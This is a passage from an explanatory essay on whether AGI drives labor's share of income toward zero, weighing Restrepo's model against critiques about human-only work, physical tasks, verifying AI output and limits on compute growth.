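In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers as a group get none of the gain. Wages outside cognitive work are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. As in the middle row of the two-task table, the workers who gain are those doing work that computers cannot yet do.

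Labor's share falls here partly because the economy cannot add capital fast enough to meet the new demand, which raises the return to capital's owners. Korinek and colleagues note that this is temporary in standard models, where people keep building machines until the return is back to normal, and all the productivity gains then go to wages. In Restrepo's model, the long-run gains go to owners of capital instead, because computers can eventually replace labor in every bottleneck. A labor share of 45 percent in 2030 would be compatible with either outcome.

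*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), the paper behind Google DeepMind's essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, studies how people and AI systems combine into firms. Its example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help others work together. When firms gain access to AI that is about as good as the average person working alone and costs 1 per copy, everyone keeps their job, but the wage of coders and writers falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and that of coordinators from 2.41 to 1.30. Total wages fall by almost a third.

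Prices fall along with wages, so this is not necessarily a counterexample to Proposition 6. By the paper's formula, AI firms can produce a unit of output for about 0.20, compared with a price of 0.30 before AI. Wages therefore buy about as much of the firms' output as before. Workers lose only to the extent that they buy things AI has not made cheaper.

The example also shows how jobs can disappear suddenly while AI improves smoothly. In Restrepo's model, everyone works at whatever wage the market offers. In one version of the example, Imas and colleagues instead let people refuse to work for less than 1, then gradually improve how well AI copies coordinate with each other. Eventually, firms staffed only by AI undercut human firms, and the number of coders and writers with jobs drops from twelve to zero. In a November 2026 summary of the work, Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects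 employment or market structure.

### Is compute or capability the tighter limit?

Whether workers face a gradual transition or sudden losses depends on which limit binds, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chip rental prices rose early in the year, and Clark recounts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute may become ten or more times as expensive before automated production brings its price down. Rising prices fit the algorithm-binding path at least as well as the gradual one. In Proposition 7, the value of compute falls throughout the gradual transition. It jumps when a breakthrough gives computers something new to do, as in the two-task table, where it rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

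Some evidence that AI capability is lagging has quickly become outdated. In 2025, Thompson and colleagues cited the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI scored 16 percent and the average person 62 percent. They suggested that surpassing humans on such tasks could take many orders of magnitude more compute, but later AI systems have scored well above 16 percent. Imas and colleagues now see coordination as the lagging ability. They cite OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents.

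Perhaps neither limit is the main one at present. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* finds that language models could in theory speed up a much broader range of tasks than people already use them to automate. In Restrepo's model, such a gap can exist only because compute has better uses. In practice, firms may also be slow to adopt AI or unable to check its work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the limit on growth is the ability to verify what AI does.

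Data from the next few years can provide little evidence about Restrepo's limit. Korinek and colleagues observe that the muted effects on the labor market so far are consistent with both a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one. Rising pay would not be conclusive either, since total wages in the two-task economy reach 505, about half of output, just before they collapse. Economists can more easily test the intermediate steps, such as whether pay in an occupation drops when computers take over the last task its workers could do.

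## Could human work stay essential, or compute stop growing?

Labor's share goes to zero in Restrepo's model because computers can eventually do every kind of work and compute never stops growing. Some critics point to work that perhaps only people can do, such as competing in sport, manual work or checking what AI has done. Others doubt that compute will keep growing.

### Work people value because a person does it

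Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to say how much compute would replace a runner. Benzell and Fradkin discussed a stricter case, the Jewish ceremony of pidyon haben, in which parents must pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family, to redeem a firstborn son from Temple service. Fradkin thought a virtual kohen could collect the money. Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

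Even if Benzell is right, the ceremony would not sustain labor's share. If the economy grows without limit, five coins per firstborn son shrink toward zero as a share of output, unless the value of silver rises as fast. Labor's share stays above zero only if spending on human-only work grows as fast as the rest of the economy.

Restrepo discussed cultural work on the last slide of his conference talk. Human performers compete with AI-generated entertainment, and he finds it hard to think of anything with cultural value as a bottleneck. He thinks performers' pay reflects how cultures allocate consumption and status. For example, he says the American football star Tom Brady would be poor if he were Colombian. Even if everyone considered some art infinitely valuable, he adds, only a few people would earn growing wages from it.

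That last reply concerns who earns the wages, not how large total wages are. If a few hundred stars took 10 percent of all income, most workers would gain nothing, but labor's share would stay at 10 percent and Proposition 5 would be false. Restrepo therefore needs the argument about competition to be right.

### Will richer people buy more human work?

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift toward a "relational sector", which Imas defined in a conversation with Patel as goods and services valued partly because a human is involved. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors, such as from farming to services, to rising incomes. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for an AI-generated one. Imas concludes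 that labor's share may shrink but will not go to zero.

Restrepo's assumption of constant returns rules out such shifts in spending, because F covers people's tastes as well as production. The economist Philip Trammell shows how much this can matter in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose a person's well-being is

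u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work the person buys. This person barely needs human work, since machines alone can provide 10 of the 11 possible units of well-being. But each additional machine-made good adds less than the one before, and eventually almost nothing. With L fixed at 1, human work takes 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

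Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to approach zero. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches and historical artifacts. Lawsuits and wars could absorb any amount of machine work, because each side wants more of it than the other has. Human services also take up the customer's time. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may turn down a free concert ticket, just as few would now accept a free ride on a slow horse. This supports Restrepo better than the superhuman therapist example, because computers would only have to offer something people prefer to the concert, not match it.

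Trammell's other reason is that people invent new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend nearly all their income on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6 percent of US GDP.

Imas answers that the relational sector extends well beyond the arts to teaching, care and hospitality, and that such sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the US. But this number includes everyone who works in those sectors, even nurses whose patients only want competent care and can't get it from a machine. The print experiment isolates the human element better, but it can't show what people would buy after machines have invented better things.

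Trammell and Imas both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. Even so, labor's share of income in the US has fallen as the country has grown richer, because technology lowered it by more than this spending pattern raised it. That favors Trammell's view of the long run, but Imas could still be right about where people will find jobs over the next few decades.

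Thompson and colleagues raise a different possibility, that people who have met their basic needs will want to work for its own sake. Restrepo's F leaves this out because it includes work only as a way to produce things. But the wish to work could keep many people busy without raising labor's share. Someone who loves making pots may make them for little or no pay, and the more people do so, the cheaper pots become.

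### Physical work

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that labor could keep a lasting share of income through physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find mathematics and logic comparatively easy, but need enormous resources for things people do without effort, such as walking and handling objects. Bara combines cognitive work (C) and physical work (P) as

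Y = C^(1−β)·P^β

and assumes that computers can never do some essential physical work. Labor's share then settles at β.

Restrepo's model gives each task its own α, so it doesn't make the assumption Bara claims to relax here, that all tasks cost the same to automate. However expensive physical work is to automate, Restrepo's limit stays the same as long as α is finite and compute keeps growing. Bara's result needs an infinite α or a ceiling on compute, as the note acknowledges.

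In the note's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work, but still a finite amount. Labor's share is 50 percent after computers take over cognitive work in year 11.5, and Bara puts it at zero by year 100. Restrepo's formula implies a slower fall, to 17 percent in year 100 and 1 percent around year 115, but the share still approaches zero.

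The dates mean little because Bara treats an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as the capacity per year, which makes the figure about 30 million times too small, and because the example's workforce is only about 500,000 people.

Bara mentions limits on energy and reaction time that might make α infinite for physical work, but human bodies already do this work within such limits. Robots are also improving, and companies have begun testing humanoid robots in car factories. These trials cover fairly repetitive jobs and don't show that robots are cheaper than people, but they make a permanent barrier across physical work less likely.

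### If computers can never do a task

Suppose that some task does stay human forever. What happens next depends on how easily other work can replace it. Let 100 people do that task (H = 100) while computers do an amount M of all other work, and let the elasticity of substitution between the two be σ:

Y = (½·M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes √(M·H).

| Elasticity | Work done by computers | Output | Labor's share | Wage |
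|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.5 |
| ½ | 10,000 | 198 | 99% | 1.96 |
| ½ | 1,000,000 | 200 | 99.99% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3,025 | 9% | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 255,025 | 1% | 25.25 |

With an elasticity of 1, which is Bara's case, labor keeps a fixed share and wages rise without limit. Below 1, the human task limits output, which stops growing at 200. Labor's share goes to 100 percent, but the wage stops growing at 2. Trammell's example of people who have enough of everything else behaves the same way, since well-being can never exceed 11.

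Above 1, labor's share goes to zero even though computers can never do the human-only task. Wages still rise without limit, so including this task overturns Restrepo's result about wages but not his result about labor's share.

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), too, more AI lowers labor's share only if the elasticity between labor and AI is above 1. But in that model, more AI raises wages only if the elasticity is below about 3. The table has no wage threshold because its only inputs are labor and compute.

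Both results still hold when only humans can do a task, provided that the task's marginal product levels off. With the function from the first section, F = X₁ + X₁·X₂/(X₁ + X₂), even if people did all of X₂ forever, their wage would approach 1 and their share of income would approach zero.

Thompson and colleagues use an economy of this kind to propose a weaker definition of AGI. Computers would only need to be able to do some set of tasks that, if all of them expanded, would be enough for output to grow without limit. AGI could then be achieved even if sport stayed human. They think most of Restrepo's insights would survive this change.

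Under the weaker definition, growth would continue, but labor's share of income might not go to zero. For example, an economy with an elasticity of 1 meets this definition because its output grows without limit as M grows, yet labor keeps half of all income forever. Labor's share does go to zero if computers could produce something with no human work at all.

The reason is that total wages can never exceed the output that would be lost if every worker quit, because the last worker hired adds the least. If computers can produce without workers, this loss becomes a negligible part of output as compute grows. In the last row of the table, output without any workers would be 250,000, or 2 percent lower. With an elasticity of 1, output without workers would be zero. The size of the loss therefore shows whether workers can keep a share of the economy's income.

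### Checking what AI does

Catalini and colleagues answer Restrepo's title directly by writing that "humans will indeed be missed." They argue that AI agents may come to do almost any task cheaply, but that people still have to find out whether the agents did it properly. Their model combines two types of work with an elasticity of 1:

effective labor = U^(1−a)·M^a

U is the steering and checking that people do, measured as their time multiplied by their experience. M is work whose quality a metric can capture. Both people and agents can do it, but agents' work counts only if people can afford to check it. Checking costs the checker's wage times the time errors take to come to light, divided by the checker's experience. A programming error may show up within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years.

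More compute makes agents cheaper but doesn't give people more time to check their work. Firms therefore deploy agents whose work nobody has properly checked, and some of those agents use up resources without producing what people wanted. Automation also eliminates the junior jobs in which people become experts, so fewer people can check the work well later.

Because the elasticity is 1, checkers keep a fixed share of the income from effective labor, however many agents there are. But this fixed share follows from the definition of U. Once a metric can capture a check, as with an automated software test, Catalini and colleagues move that check from U to M. U is left with only the checking that computers cannot do, so its α is infinite. Premise 1 says that no such work remains once AGI is complete. They therefore dispute Restrepo's premise, and his derivation still stands.

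Their best reason for rejecting the premise is that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. If so, a thousand copies would do no better than one, and no amount of compute would replace a person. But if developers can build checkers that make different mistakes, or test the work by experiment, then α for checking is high but finite, and Restrepo's results hold.

Catalini and colleagues also describe the human part of the work as a retreating frontier, because experts who check AI produce data that is later used to automate their own jobs. Yet the exponent 1 − a stays fixed while the human work it represents shrinks. If the exponent also shrank, the checkers' share would fall.

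Taking responsibility for mistakes could remain human work for longer. A law might require a human doctor to sign every diagnosis, however good the AI is. As with the kohen, a rule would reserve the work for people. But someone who guarantees a diagnosis needs money to pay for errors, so some of the income would go to capital. The argument is more convincing for the transition, when the few people able to check the AI's work could earn high wages until computers can do it.

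### Could compute stop growing?

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. Progress on graphics chips, which train most AI systems, has held up longer. But their components are also approaching the size of atoms, so they face the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, doubling computing power requires doubling spending.

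They add that extra compute sometimes improves AI only slightly. For example, AI scored low on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 even after the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. They also cite an estimate that, for many visual tasks computers can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute might never exceed some finite amount. This can happen in the two-task economy. Suppose matching a worker in task 2 takes 16 units of compute instead of 4, and investors build more compute only if each unit earns at least 0.2 a year, to cover wear and interest. If computers did both tasks, each unit would earn 0.125, so investors stop building long before computers take on task 2. The economy ends up with 525 units of compute, all in task 1, and an output of 250, of which workers receive 58 percent.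 People keep doing task 2, even though every α is finite, because the compute needed to automate it would earn too little to cover wear and interest.

Progress in AI weakens this objection. AI systems have since scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2, and costs may more than halve each year. Thompson and colleagues cite a 22,000-fold gain from better training algorithms from 2014 to 2023, or about threefold a year. If the compute needed to do a task fell as fast, it would drop a thousandfold in a little over six years, compared with ten years if it halved annually. A threefold fall in both α's would also raise what a unit of compute earns in the example from 0.125 to 0.375, so investors would start building again.

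However, automating a job takes more than an AI that scores well on benchmarks. A factory that automates inspection also has to buy cameras and rearrange its production line, and those costs may fall much more slowly than the cost of the AI.

More efficient AI can reduce labor's share even without new chips, because a lower α reduces every worker's compute equivalent (CEU). With the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and the low estimate for human brains, the ceiling on labor's share is 99.5 percent. If every worker's CEU fell a thousandfold while compute stayed constant, the ceiling would drop to about 17 percent.

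α can't keep falling forever, since under Premise 1 each α settles above zero and algorithms have theoretical limits. Once each α has settled, labor's share can fall further only if compute grows. Better scores and algorithms don't show whether chipmakers can get past the physical limits on chips, and they have little bearing on whether people will keep paying to watch human athletes.

### A century after AGI

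Benzell put the chance that labor's share would fall very far within a century of AGI, to perhaps 5, 10 or 20 percent, at over 90 percent. But he gave less than a 10 percent chance that it would fall below 1 percent in that time, and Fradkin also thought this unlikely.

Slow growth in compute would not be enough to make both forecasts come true. The ceiling on labor's share falls to 1 percent when compute is 99 times the total for human workers. Based on the estimates for human brains, that is between 20,000 and 20 million times the capacity of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Compute growing at 20 percent a year would reach that level in 54 to 92 years, and it has recently grown much faster.

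Benzell's second forecast therefore depends mainly on some work staying human. Besides the payment to the kohen, he imagined AI might automate 90 percent of jobs, then 95, then 97, with the remaining jobs so essential that the people doing them still earn a large share of income a hundred years later. In that case, labor's share could stay high for most of the century and then collapse once computers can do the last of those jobs.
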